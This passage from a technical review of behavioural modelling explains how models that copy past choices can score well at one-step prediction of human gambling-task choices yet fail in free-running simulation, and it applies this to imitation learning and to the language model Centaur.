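Here $\phi$ determines how much of the old value remains. Both rules then convert the values into choice probabilities as in the slot-machine model, with a fitted parameter $\theta$ in place of the 2.5.

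This example shows why decay makes copying easy. Two machines each pay 0.5 every time, so payoffs give no reason to prefer either. Both values start at 0.5, with $\eta = \phi = 0.5$ and $\theta = 2.5$.

| Player's choice | Decay rule: $V_A$ | Decay rule: $V_B$ | Decay rule: next probability of A | Delta rule: next probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
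| A | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

Under the delta rule, a payoff of 0.5 leaves a value of 0.5 unchanged. The decay rule keeps a running record of the player's recent choices. If $\phi$ is 0, the last choice has a value of $u$ and the other option has a value of 0, so the probability of repeating is always $1/(1+e^{-\theta u})$. Setting $\theta u$ to $\ln 98$, or about 4.6, makes this probability 98/99. So when payoffs are constant and positive, the repetition model is a special case of the decay rule.

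People may really lose interest in options they have not tried for a while, as the decay rule assumes. But a good one-step score is weak evidence for this, because the rule would also score well on a player who merely kept pressing the same button.

### Separating copying from learning

Yechiam and Ert devised a test called equal payoff series extraction. For each real player, they construct an artificial one who makes the same choices but receives the same constant payoff from every option, based on the real player's average gains and losses. They then fit the model to both players. A model can predict the artificial player's choices only from past choices, because the payoffs do not distinguish the options.

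Their measure of fit is

$$G^2 = 2\,(\ln L_{\text{model}} - \ln L_{\text{baseline}})$$

where $L$ is the probability that a model gives to the whole record of choices. The baseline gives each option a constant probability, equal to the player's overall share of choices for it. A $G^2$ of 20 over 100 choices means that the model's log loss is 0.1 nats per choice below the baseline's. If $G'^2$ is the same measure for the artificial player, the part of the fit that depends on payoffs is

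$$\Delta G^2 = G^2 - G'^2$$

In the experiment, 48 students at the Technion in Israel each played four versions of a game with three unmarked buttons, for 100 rounds per version. One button gave a fixed number of points, one was moderately risky and one was very risky. In one version, the safe button gave 0 points, the moderately risky one added or subtracted 1, and the very risky one added or subtracted 2. The versions differed in whether losses were possible and in whether the riskier buttons gave more points on average. For half of the students, the experimenters added a little random noise to the payoffs, which made eight conditions.

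Averaged over the conditions with and without losses, the figures in the paper's tables come out as follows.

| Rule | Conditions | $G^2$, real payoffs | $G'^2$, equal payoffs | $\Delta G^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | Losses possible | 11.9 | −3.6 | 15.5 |
| Delta | Gains only | 10.3 | −0.7 | 11.0 |
| Decay | Losses possible | 16.4 | 16.3 | 0.1 |
| Decay | Gains only | 24.1 | 21.3 | 2.8 |

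The decay rule scores much better than the delta rule on the usual measure. But it predicts the artificial players nearly as well as the real ones, while the delta rule can hardly predict the artificial players at all. In three of the eight conditions, the decay rule fitted the choices better on average with a meaningless constant payoff than with the payoffs people had received. Real payoffs improved the delta rule's fit in 78 per cent of cases and the decay rule's in 59 per cent. $G'^2$ barely changed when Yechiam and Ert tripled the constant payoff or cut it to a third.

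The subtraction separates copying from learning imperfectly. Yechiam and Ert fitted new parameters to each artificial player, so $G'^2$ measures how well a rule can copy, rather than how much it copies with the parameters fitted to the real record. They also acknowledge that the method does not separate interactions between choices and payoffs, such as a tendency to repeat a choice only after a win. But the gap between the two rules is so wide that these objections seem unlikely to reverse it.

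### From fitted parameters to free-running simulation

Yechiam and Ert also ran the fitted models freely, which most studies of such models omit. They simulated 1,000 runs using each player's parameters from one-step fitting, both in the condition used for fitting and in the condition with different average payoffs. Where possible, they reused the payoffs that the real player had encountered. They then checked whether the average simulated choice probabilities were closer to the player's choices than random picking would be.

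| Rule | Same condition, losses | Same condition, gains | Other condition, losses | Other condition, gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | 64% | 54% | 69% | 58% |
| Delta | 59% | 63% | 73% | 63% |
| Delta, with a penalty for copying | 78% | 67% | 84% | 66% |

The percentages are the share of cases in which the simulation beat random picking. The results in the top two rows are weak, since random picking came closer to the real choices in 36 to 46 per cent of cases even when the model ran in the condition it was fitted to. Yet both rules had, on average, beaten the baseline at one-step prediction in every condition.

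The delta rule transferred to the other condition slightly better than the decay rule. It made the better prediction in 57 per cent of cases, and its median squared error was 0.21, against 0.22 for the decay rule. Oddly, most of the percentages are higher for the other condition than for the one used to fit the parameters, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

In the versions with losses, simulations tended to be more accurate for players whose fit had a larger payoff-based part, with correlations of about 0.26 for both rules. The copying part was not significantly related to accuracy. In the versions without losses, neither part was significantly related to accuracy.

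The last row of the table comes from a change in how Yechiam and Ert fitted the delta rule. They subtracted a penalty $H$ from the log-likelihood, equal to the amount by which the same parameters beat random guessing on the artificial player:

$$H = \max\{\ln L_{\text{model}}^{\text{equal}} - \ln L_{\text{random}}^{\text{equal}},\; 0\}$$

Parameters that can predict choices without informative payoffs therefore receive a lower score. The penalty clearly improved free-running simulation in the same condition. The paper also reports a significant improvement in the other condition on a one-sided test, although the test statistic of 1.58 is slightly below the usual cut-off of 1.64. Yechiam and Ert did not try the penalty on the decay rule, which copies past choices much more. The penalty is still easy to apply, because it needs no new data and only one extra calculation for each set of parameters.

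### The same rules in other tasks

A change in average payoffs is a mild test of transfer. Yechiam and Busemeyer (2008), in *Evaluating generalizability and parameter consistency in learning models*, had 180 students play three two-button games that differed more clearly. In one game, the buttons had different averages but equal variability. Another had a rare large outcome, and in the third, the button with the better average was extremely variable. Half of the students played versions in which most outcomes were gains, and the other half played the same games with all signs reversed. Psychologists have compared many learning models on gambling tasks that combine these features.

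The decay rule fitted better overall than the delta rule in the games with gains. On a version of $G^2$ that penalises extra parameters, the decay rule beat the baseline by 13.7 in the game with different averages, and the delta rule beat it by 8.4. In the game with the rare outcome, the margins were 11.4 and 2.7. Neither rule beat the baseline in the highly variable game.

Yechiam and Busemeyer then used each person's parameters from one game to predict the same person's choices in the other two. With parameters from the highly variable game, the delta rule beat random guessing for 74 per cent of people and the decay rule for 59 per cent. With parameters from either of the other games, both rules usually did worse than random guessing. The most useful parameters therefore came from the game in which the models fitted worst. Yechiam and Busemeyer suspect that people learned slowly in that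 game and kept reacting to payoffs from round to round. In the other games, a player may settle on a button early and then mostly repeat that choice, which gives little information about how the player responds to payoffs.

When payoffs are mostly losses, the decay rule makes an option less attractive each time someone chooses it, while the values of unchosen options drift back towards zero. The rule therefore cannot describe a player who settles on one button. To correct this, Yechiam and Busemeyer subtracted the worst payoff met so far from every payoff, which makes them all positive or zero. The decay rule then fitted slightly better than the delta rule, but the difference was not significant. With parameters from the highly variable game, the delta rule again transferred better, beating random guessing for 81 per cent of people, compared with 65 per cent for the decay rule.

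These tests are one-step predictions in a new task, not free-running simulations. The percentages also overstate how well the rules transferred. In the games with gains, a few very bad predictions pulled the average for both rules slightly below random guessing, even with the best parameters. The parameters also didn't look much like stable traits, since the highest correlation between people's delta-rule parameters in two games was 0.24. Neither rule, when fitted to a person in one task, can be relied on to simulate that person well in another.

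### Payoffs that people saw but did not receive

The two ways of fitting can also lead to different psychological conclusions. In some tasks, players see the payoff of the option they chose and what the other option would have paid. Studies that score one-step predictions have generally found that people give these missed payoffs less weight than the payoffs they receive, while studies that simulate whole runs have found that they weight the two equally.

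Yechiam and Rakow examined this conflict with data from 40 people, almost all students, who each played four games of 100 rounds. In each game, the odds on one of two machines changed gradually over 40 rounds, so that the better machine became the worse one. The model was a delta rule that also updates the unchosen option, multiplying the learning rate for that option by a weight $\gamma$. A $\gamma$ of 1 gives both options equal weight, and a smaller $\gamma$ means that people discount the payoffs they missed.

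| Permitted weight on missed payoffs | Fit to the same game | Transfer to the other games |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ($\gamma = 1$) | 32.4 | 9.3 |
| Equal or smaller ($\gamma$ from 0 to 1) | 46.3 | 1.0 |
| Smaller or larger ($\gamma$ from 0 to 5) | 47.8 | −10.6 |

Higher numbers are better in both columns. The model with equal weight clearly has the worst one-step score, and the most flexible model's estimate of $\gamma$ was below 1 in 74 per cent of cases. The order of the models reverses when they predict the other games. Yechiam and Rakow conclude that the apparent discount came from over-fitting, and that the usual penalty for extra parameters was too small to prevent it. The data don't fully support this conclusion, because the model with equal weight did not predict the other games significantly better than the model that allows only a discount.

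The formula suggests a further explanation. With $\gamma = 1$, the model updates both values in the same way whichever machine the player picks. Its choice probabilities therefore depend only on the payoffs, so it can't copy the player's past choices. If the machines pay out independently of what the player does, these probabilities are the same in one-step prediction and in free-running simulation, and errors in earlier choices can't compound. With any other $\gamma$, the values depend on which machine the player picked, and fitting can exploit this. Part of the better one-step score may therefore come from information about past choices rather than from how people treat missed payoffs.

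When researchers fit a model by simulation, a run usually yields only a few choice shares to compare with the data, while fitting one step ahead to a record of 100 choices yields 100 predictions to score. Yechiam and Rakow point out that critics consider a few shares too little data for fitting individual people. These critics instead recommend fitting one step ahead and testing the result on other tasks, or fitting several tasks together.

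### Imitators that copy the previous action

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem in imitation learning, and de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named it "causal confusion" in 2019. In their example, a program learns to drive from video of a human driver's view. If the picture includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, the program can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. It will predict recorded drives very well, but when it drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it may never start to brake. De Haan and colleagues also trained imitators on Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen. These imitators played worse than those trained on the ordinary screen, despite having more information.

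Also in 2019, Codevilla and colleagues described a similar problem that involved no dashboard light. In recorded driving, a stationary car is usually still stationary a moment later. Neural networks that received the car's current speed learned this regularity, and so learned the repetition model without anyone building it in. Some of them stopped the car and never set off again.

Several remedies followed. De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then used either corrections from the expert or rewards from trial runs to find a subset that worked. In 2020, Wen and colleagues used adversarial training to remove information about the previous action from a network's summary of recent observations, while keeping what it needed to predict the next action. A year later, they gave more weight during training to the moments when the expert's action changed.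 In the slot-machine record, the switch in round 56 would get more weight. In a behaviour model of people, however, the extra weight will make the simulated players switch too often unless one corrects for it.

Ortega and colleagues gave a more general account in 2021, showing that copying can mislead even when every one-step prediction is perfect. Suppose the recorded players are experts who know from the start which machine is better, but the records do not contain this knowledge. Every expert picks the better machine 100 times. A model that always repeats the previous choice therefore predicts every choice after the first with certainty, and its log loss on those choices is zero. In a free-running simulation, the model picks its first machine at random, so in half of all runs it starts on the worse machine and stays there to the end.

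This is consistent with the chain rule, because payouts in the simulation do not have the distribution that the argument requires. In the records, the first machine chosen is always the one that pays out 80 per cent of the time, because the expert knew which one to choose. In the simulation, the first machine is the poor one half the time. The model's own random choice of A, unlike an expert's, is no evidence that A pays well. The same can happen with simulated customers or users, because real ones often know what they want before they type anything.

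### Habits are real too

A behaviour model should sometimes use past choices, because people do repeat themselves. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig argued in 2019 that a habit can grow stronger each time someone repeats an action, whatever the result. Even in Yechiam and Busemeyer's experiments, many players settled on one button in the second half of a game. Simulated players with no tendency to repeat would switch far too often.

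Leaving repetition out of a model can also distort the rest of it. Katahira (2018) showed that if people tend to repeat choices and the model has no term for this, they may appear to learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. Standard tests of fit may not catch the mistake. Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, fitted common learning models to simulated behaviour and found that incomplete models can still pass many of these tests.

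So a model should usually include repetition as a separate term beside the response to payoffs. Wilson and Collins discuss a model of this type. A simple version for the two slot machines is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\beta\,(V_A - V_B) + \kappa c]}}$$

where $c$ is 1 if the last choice was A and −1 if it was B. The parameter $\beta$ measures the response to payoffs, and $\kappa$ measures the tendency to repeat. With $\beta = 0$ and $\kappa = 4.6$, this is the repetition model again.

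When such a model runs on its own, its behavior depends on the balance between the two parameters. For example, if a simulated player has only ever played A, $V_B$ is still 0.5. We assume $V_A$ equals A's average payout, which is 0.8 before the swap and 0.2 some rounds after it.

| $\beta$ | $\kappa$ | Chance per round of leaving A before the swap | Chance per round of leaving A after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
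| 0 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.007 | 0.73 |

In an actual run, $V_A$ fluctuates after every payout, so these figures are only rough. With $\beta = 2.5$ and $\kappa = 4.6$, the model responds to payoffs, but about a third of the simulated players who are on A at the swap would still never leave it. Only the last row describes behavior like that of a player who stays on A while it pays and leaves soon after it stops.

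That balance is hard to estimate by one-step fitting from a record like the one with the switch in round 56. The 98 repeated choices mostly show that the player tends to stay, which a high $\kappa$ explains just as well as a strong preference for a machine that pays. Only the rounds around the swap, when habit and payoffs favour different machines, help distinguish these explanations, and they contain a single switch. A task in which the odds swap every 20 rounds would give a much better estimate of $\beta$ from the same number of choices, even though the log loss would be worse because the player would be harder to predict.

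## Evidence from gambling tasks

Since 2008, psychologists have used a card game called the Iowa gambling task to test the same family of learning models by both one-step prediction and free-running simulation. Antoine Bechara and colleagues introduced the game in 1994, and researchers now use it mostly to study poor decision-making in clinical groups, such as people with addictions or brain injuries. A player starts with $2,000 of play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays a reward, and some also carry a loss. The player doesn't know the payoffs or the number of draws.

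| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per card | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Number of losses in 10 cards | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Total loss in 10 cards | 1,250 | 1,250 | 250 | 250 |
| Net result of 10 cards | −250 | −250 | +250 | +250 |

Decks A and B pay more per card but lose money over time, so a good player should learn to prefer C and D, but many healthy people don't. *Validating the PVL-Delta model for the Iowa gambling task* (Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers, 2013) reports the choices of 394 healthy participants. Only 54 drew at least 65 per cent of their cards from C and D, while 139 drew that share from B and D, the decks that rarely produce a loss. Another 18 strongly preferred A and B. A realistic set of simulated players should include all three types, as well as players like the many participants who had no strong preference.

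### The models

All but the simplest of these models work much like the slot-machine model. They turn each payoff into a subjective value, called its utility, and use it to update a running value for the chosen deck. They then convert the four deck values into choice probabilities.

The Expectancy Valence model (EV), which Busemeyer and Stout published in 2002, weighs gains against losses with a single parameter $w$ and updates the deck values with the delta rule:

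$$u = w \cdot \text{gain} - (1-w) \cdot \text{loss}$$

The Prospect Valence Learning model (PVL) takes its utility from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice. For a net payoff $x$,

$$u = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda |x|^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, a payoff ten times as large feels less than ten times as large. If $\lambda$ is above 1, losses weigh more than gains of the same size. PVL uses the decay rule, and its variant PVL-Delta uses the same utility function with the delta rule.

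The choice of utility function affects which players a model can simulate. *Decomposing the roles of perseveration and expected value representation* (Worthy, Pang and Byrne, 2013) lists the payoffs card by card, so we can calculate the average utility of each deck. The figures below use payoffs in hundreds of dollars and $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Deck | EV, $w = 0.5$ | PVL, $\lambda = 1$ | PVL, $\lambda = 2$ |
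|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.69 |
| B | −0.13 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

In EV, decks A and B have the same average utility as each other for any $w$, as do C and D. An EV player can therefore develop a lasting preference for B and D only by forgetting their rare losses. In PVL, a net loss of 1,150 counts only 3.4 times as much as a gain of 100 when $\lambda$ is 1, so B ranks first and D second. Raising $\lambda$ to 2 puts C and D ahead, so changing this one parameter can switch a simulated player's preference from the decks with rare losses to the profitable decks.

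Worthy and colleagues proposed the Value-Plus-Perseverance model (VPP), which separates a deck's value from the tendency to keep choosing it:

$$V_j = \omega E_j + (1-\omega) P_j$$

Here $E_j$ is the deck's value according to PVL-Delta. The perseverance strength $P_j$ fades over time. It also changes by one fitted amount after a gain from the deck and by another after a loss. A negative amount makes the player more likely to leave the deck. VPP has eight parameters, compared with three for EV and four for PVL.

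The Outcome-Representation Learning model (ORL), which Haines and colleagues published in 2018, also has a perseverance term. It learns separately from gains and losses, and it tracks how often each deck wins as well as how much it pays. Deck B can therefore still attract a simulated player who has correctly learned that the deck loses money on average. In 2019, Ligneul proposed the Value plus Sequential Exploration model (VSE), in which a bonus can draw players towards decks they have not tried recently.

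### The generalisation criterion

Researchers comparing such models need a test that does not simply favour the most flexible one. In cross-validation, they fit the models to part of the data and score them on the rest. Binz and colleagues used a version of this, holding out some participants in each experiment. In *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, Busemeyer and Wang (2000) object that both parts come from the same experimental design. With enough data, the two parts become statistically almost identical, so a complex model that fits the first part better will almost certainly fit the second part better too.

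Their alternative, the generalisation criterion, uses two different designs. Researchers fit models $a$ and $b$ to a calibration design $X_1$ and then use the same parameters to predict behaviour in a new design $X_2$. If $D$ measures the mismatch between predictions and data, such as log loss, the comparison is

$$g = D_a(X_2;\, \hat\theta_a) - D_b(X_2;\, \hat\theta_b)$$

where $\hat\theta_a$ and $\hat\theta_b$ are the parameters fitted on $X_1$. A positive $g$ favours model $b$. The calibration design must provide precise parameter estimates, and the new design must include conditions in which the models make clearly different predictions. If either requirement fails, the researchers have to choose different designs.

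The criterion is a harder test than cross-validation, but a model can still do well on it by copying past choices. The slot-machine model, for example, repeats the last choice with probability 98/99. Suppose the odds in a new game swap every 20 rounds, and the player switches machines once after each swap. The model's log loss rises from 0.056 to 0.20 nats, which is still far better than the 0.69 from guessing, but payouts still have no effect on its free-running simulations.

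Changing the task and changing whose choices make up the history are therefore separate difficulties, and researchers can test for either or both.

| | The player's true choices form the history | The model's own choices form the history |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | Ordinary fit and cross-validation | Simulation with fitted parameters |
| New task | Short-term generalisation | Long-term generalisation |

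### Different winners for short and long predictions

*Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method* (Ahn, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2008) made three of these four comparisons, leaving out simulation in the same task. It tested eight models, each combining one of two utility functions, one of two learning rules and one of two rules for turning values into choices. Participants played both the Iowa task and the Soochow gambling task. In the Soochow task, the decks that lose money overall pay out on most draws, while the profitable decks lose on most draws. The study fitted each person's parameters on one task and used them to predict that person's choices on the other.

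Models with the prospect utility generalised well, but the best learning rule depended on the horizon. The decay rule was better for short-term predictions and the delta rule for long-term ones, and PVL-Delta best predicted whole sequences of choices. However, the delta rule also did better at predicting one step ahead when Yechiam and Busemeyer applied parameters from their most variable game to other games.

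In *Absolute performance of reinforcement-learning models for the Iowa Gambling Task* (2014), Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers tested EV, PVL and PVL-Delta on two idealised data sets and five published ones. All three models fitted the observed choices acceptably, but only PVL-Delta reproduced the main patterns when used to generate choices from the fitted parameters.

A model can appear to fit a player's choices and still fail in simulation. Suppose a model repeats the last choice with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the other three decks at random. If a player takes 60 per cent of cards from deck D, the model's one-step predictions give D an average share of about 55 per cent, which looks like a decent fit. The predictions favour D because each one uses the player's actual previous choice. In free-running simulations with a random first choice, the model uses its own previous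 choices instead, and each deck's average share is 25 per cent.

Choosing a model by its fit rather than by its performance in simulation can change a clinical conclusion. Ahn, Vasilev and colleagues (2014), in *Decision-making in stimulant and opiate addicts in protracted abstinence*, studied 38 people with a history of amphetamine dependence, 43 with a history of heroin dependence and 48 healthy controls in Bulgaria. Most of the former users had stopped long before. VPP fitted the choices best, but PVL and PVL-Delta did better in simulation and in tests of parameter recovery, in which researchers simulate players with known parameters and check whether fitting the simulated choices recovers those parameters.

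In all three models, heroin users were less averse to losses than the controls. For amphetamine users, VPP showed no clear difference from the controls, while PVL showed greater sensitivity to rewards, and nobody knows which result is right. A researcher who chose the model by its fit would have described the amphetamine users as normal, while one who gave more weight to simulation could have concluded that they were unusually drawn to rewards.

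### What a failed simulation proves

Konstantinidis, Speekenbrink and colleagues published a comment on the 2014 paper by Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers. They pointed out that the test of fit and the simulation test had produced inconsistent results about which model to prefer, and warned against judging a model by either test alone. In their view, finding a good model of the Iowa task requires a wide range of methods.

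The reply, *ŵ=.2, â=.8, ĉ=.6* (2015), accepts this point but says that Steingroever and colleagues wanted to test whether each model was adequate, not to rank the models. Their reason was that a model can outperform its rivals and still describe people badly, in which case its parameters may not mean what their names suggest. A fitted value for "loss aversion", for example, is informative about a patient only if the model adequately describes the patient's choices.

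The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests, because the comment is about how to choose among models and the reply is about when to trust the chosen one. A failed simulation is enough reason not to use that model with those parameters to simulate players, however many other tests it passes. It is less clear what the failure implies about psychology, since a model that describes loss aversion correctly can still fail in simulation because it leaves out one habit.

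Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin took the stricter position in 2017 that predictive scores only rank candidate models, so a researcher has to simulate a model to reject it. The researcher first names the effect the model is meant to explain, such as switching choices after rewards reverse. If simulations with the fitted parameters do not show the effect, the model is wrong about it, even if it has the best predictive score. They recommend using this test alongside ordinary model comparison.

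The repetition model predicted the player who switched slot machines once better than the learning model did, but the switches in its simulations are unrelated to the swap. A researcher who wanted to explain how people respond to reversals would have to reject the repetition model. Its better score on the 98 repeated choices can't make up for this, because the researcher wasn't trying to explain those choices.

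One objection to making this a general rule is that a simulation may fail because of the model's parameters rather than its structure. Yechiam and Ert's penalty for copying, for example, clearly improved the delta rule's simulations by changing only its fitted parameters. Before rejecting a model's structure, a researcher should therefore check whether other reasonable ways of fitting it also fail.

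The result also depends on which effect one tests. PVL-Delta was the only model that passed the simulation test in 2014. But when Steingroever and colleagues searched its whole range of parameters, they found that it could not account for a preference for the losing decks A and B. Of the 394 healthy people, 18 strongly showed that preference. It seems sensible to reject a model only for uses that depend on a pattern it cannot produce, since few models can produce every real pattern. PVL-Delta might be good enough for piloting an experiment on typical players, but a poor choice for studying people who keep gambling at a loss.

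A bad model can also pass a test based on group averages. If half of all players always choose deck C and the other half always choose deck D, a model in which every simulated player tosses a coin between the two will reproduce the group's average shares, even though no real player chooses that way. Researchers therefore also have to check whether simulated players differ from one another as real players do.

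### When the best predictor is also the best simulator

The gap between prediction and simulation does not appear in every study. Worthy and colleagues had 35 students play the Iowa task and fitted seven models to each student's choices. They scored the models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the total log loss plus 2 for every parameter, so lower is better. The AIC can be converted to an approximate log loss per choice.

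| Model | Parameters | AIC | Log loss per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPP | 8 | 211.8 | 0.98 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 2 | 231.8 | 1.14 |
| EV with the decay rule | 3 | 232.9 | 1.13 |
| PVL | 4 | 233.9 | 1.13 |
| PVL-Delta | 4 | 246.6 | 1.19 |
| Fixed share for each deck | 3 | 261.4 | 1.28 |
| EV | 3 | 265.0 | 1.29 |

Guessing at random among four decks would give a loss of 1.39. The win-stay-lose-shift model has no deck values, only a probability of staying with a deck after a gain and a probability of leaving it after a loss. It still fitted better than PVL-Delta, which is further evidence that a model can predict choices fairly well from what the player did last.

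Worthy and colleagues then ran 1,000 free-running simulations with each of the learning models, using parameters fitted to the students. VPP produced the most realistic choices. It slightly underestimated how often the students drew from the losing decks, but its simulated players changed decks 61.75 times on average, compared with about 62 for the students. The delta-rule models switched too often, and the decay-rule models switched too rarely. VPP can avoid both errors because it uses separate numbers for a deck's value and the habit of choosing it.

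Earlier work had found that VPP was strong at short-term prediction and that PVL-Delta was strong at long-term simulation and parameter recovery. Haines and colleagues looked for a model that did all three well. Using data from 393 people at several research sites, they concluded that ORL offered the best compromise. This is a weaker claim than saying ORL was best on every test, but it shows that researchers don't always have to give up one ability to gain another.

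*Sequential exploration in the Iowa gambling task* (Ligneul, 2019) reports a clearer case, in which two models predicted the next choice almost equally well but one did better when they ran on their own. Ligneul fitted VSE and its rivals to the choices of 504 people, then simulated one artificial player for each set of fitted parameters. When the models predicted each choice from the person's real history, VSE reproduced 59.2 per cent of choices and VPP 58.7 per cent, which was not a significant difference. In simulation, VSE reproduced 42.5 per cent and VPP 39 per cent, a highly significant difference. Chance would give 25 per cent.

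The fall from 59 to 43 per cent does not in itself show that VSE is defective, because real choices are partly random and even a perfect simulated player makes its own random choices. If someone picks a favourite deck with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1, an exact copy of that person will match only 52 per cent of the original's choices on average. Matching choices draw by draw is therefore a poor measure of how realistic a simulation is, though it can help rank models on the same test.

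*Forgetting phenomena in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Yang, Xie and Wang, 2025) proposes a model in which one forgetting parameter affects both the memory of payoffs and the appeal of neglected decks. The model fitted data from 504 healthy people in ten studies better than five established models did, and its values for two measures of how people explore the decks were close to the real ones. Yang and colleagues devised both measures, so other researchers would need to repeat the test with measures designed independently of the model.

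Their model also starts from the decks that people tend to choose first. In the data, 38 per cent of players began with deck A and only 16 per cent with deck D. Including this preference lowers the log loss by about 0.05 nats on the first choice, or 0.0005 nats when averaged over 100 choices, so researchers who judge a model by one-step scores have almost no reason to include it. But in a free-running simulation, the first card can influence every later choice.

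Nedaei Janbesaraei, Hadian Rasanan and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison, in *Do Human Reinforcement Learning Models Account for Key Experimental Choice Patterns*. They pooled 45 data sets with 1,428 healthy and clinical participants and compared six models, including ORL and VSE. VSE scored best on both AIC and the related Bayesian information criterion (BIC). They attribute this to VSE's balanced ability to produce all the choice patterns seen in experiments, and suggest that the search for a suitable model of the Iowa task may be over.

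That conclusion seems premature. The researchers simulated each model across its whole range of parameters, which shows that some parameters produce a given pattern, but not that the parameters fitted to a particular person do. The predictive scores are also limited. According to *Bayes factors for reinforcement-learning models of the Iowa Gambling Task* (2016), the usual BIC comparison accounts for complexity only by counting parameters, but two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in flexibility.

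| Study | Data | Best at one-step prediction | Best in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues, 2008 | Two tasks per person | Decay rule | Delta rule |
| Worthy and colleagues, 2013 | 35 students | VPP | VPP |
| Steingroever and colleagues, 2014 | Two idealised and five published data sets | All three models acceptable | PVL-Delta |
| Ahn and colleagues, 2014 | 129 former drug users and controls | VPP | PVL and PVL-Delta |
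| Haines and colleagues, 2018 | 393 people | ORL as a compromise | ORL as a compromise |
| Ligneul, 2019 | 504 people | VSE, level with VPP | VSE |
| Nedaei Janbesaraei and colleagues, 2024 | 1,428 people | VSE | VSE has a balanced range of possible patterns |
| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | 504 people | The new forgetting model | The new model is close to the data on two measures |

These rows are not independent evidence, because some of the studies share data and several of the winning models come from the researchers who ran the comparison. The studies' measures of simulation quality also differ, ranging from the share of choices from each of the four decks to the number of switches between decks.

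Still, a plausible pattern is that the two tests disagree when some models can copy past choices more easily than others. They disagreed in 2008, when the candidates included both decay and delta rules, which differ in this way. They agreed in 2010, when Fridberg and colleagues compared EV with PVL-Delta in two data sets. Both models use the delta rule, so neither could gain much by copying, and PVL-Delta did better at both prediction and simulation. VPP and VSE, which did best on both tests in other studies, have a separate term for repeating or exploring, so their deck values do not also have to represent that tendency.

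VPP's results in the Bulgarian study do not fit this pattern, because VPP simulated choices worse than the PVL models despite its separate perseverance term. This may be because the study had different participants and used a different version of the game, in which the losing decks became worse after every ten cards. VPP's poor parameter recovery suggests another explanation. If one player's record is too short to estimate eight parameters reliably, fitting may give habit and payoffs the wrong weights without much effect on the one-step score. Simulated players would then rely on habit too much or too little.

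## Language models trained on human choices

The models in the gambling studies have two to eight adjustable parameters, whose meanings a researcher sets in advance. A neural network can instead learn its own summary of the history. In 2019, Dezfouli and colleagues fitted recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, to the choices of 101 people in a two-button game. About two thirds of these people had unipolar or bipolar depression. The networks predicted the next choice better than standard learning models did. When the networks then played the game on their own, they also reproduced an odd habit of the participants, who stayed on a button less often after a reward than after no reward. The simplest learning models did the opposite.

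These networks could simulate only the game they were fitted to, so psychologists could not use them to try out a new game. Language models can take a description of any task as input, which is why researchers have turned to them as general-purpose simulated participants.

### Centaur and its one-step scores

Binz and colleagues built Centaur to predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that a researcher can describe in words. They compiled a dataset, Psych-101, from the records of 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw, what they chose and what happened next.

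Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open language model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict the participants' choices. Training kept the original parameters fixed and adjusted only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. Only the participants' choices counted towards the training loss. A single pass over the data took about five days on one graphics processor, and longer training led to over-fitting. Training used ordinary teacher forcing, so Centaur never trained on the consequences of its own choices.

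| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Models built for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A known task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The figures are log losses. A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a probability of 64 per cent to what the person did, compared with 57 per cent for the models psychologists had designed for each task. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment. In the game with three slot machines, the specialised model used parameters from a two-machine game and did only slightly better than guessing, which would give a loss of 1.10.

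Part of Centaur's advantage may come from how Binz and colleagues fitted the simpler models. They used one set of parameters for all participants in an experiment because they wanted to predict people outside the training data. After a few rounds, Centaur can pick up a new person's preference for one button, which a simple learning model with shared parameters may be unable to represent. This advantage is legitimate in one-step prediction, but a free-running simulation has no person to adapt to, so any consistent behavior has to come from Centaur's own earlier choices.

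### The free-running tests by Centaur's authors

Binz and colleagues recognised that free-running simulation is a much harder test, and they ran it in three experiments.

One test of Centaur used the horizon task, a series of short games with two slot machines. In each game, the experimenter dictates the first four choices, then the player makes one or six free choices. "Horizon" refers to the number of free choices left, not the length of a simulation. Centaur's simulated players averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. A statistical test supported the claim that the two averages differ by less than 3 points, but this margin is generous. Picking at random earns about 50 points in Hou's version of the task, and if the same is true here, a random player would also come within 3 points of the human average. Better evidence of similarity is that Centaur's simulated players were about as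 willing as people were to try the machine they had less information about.

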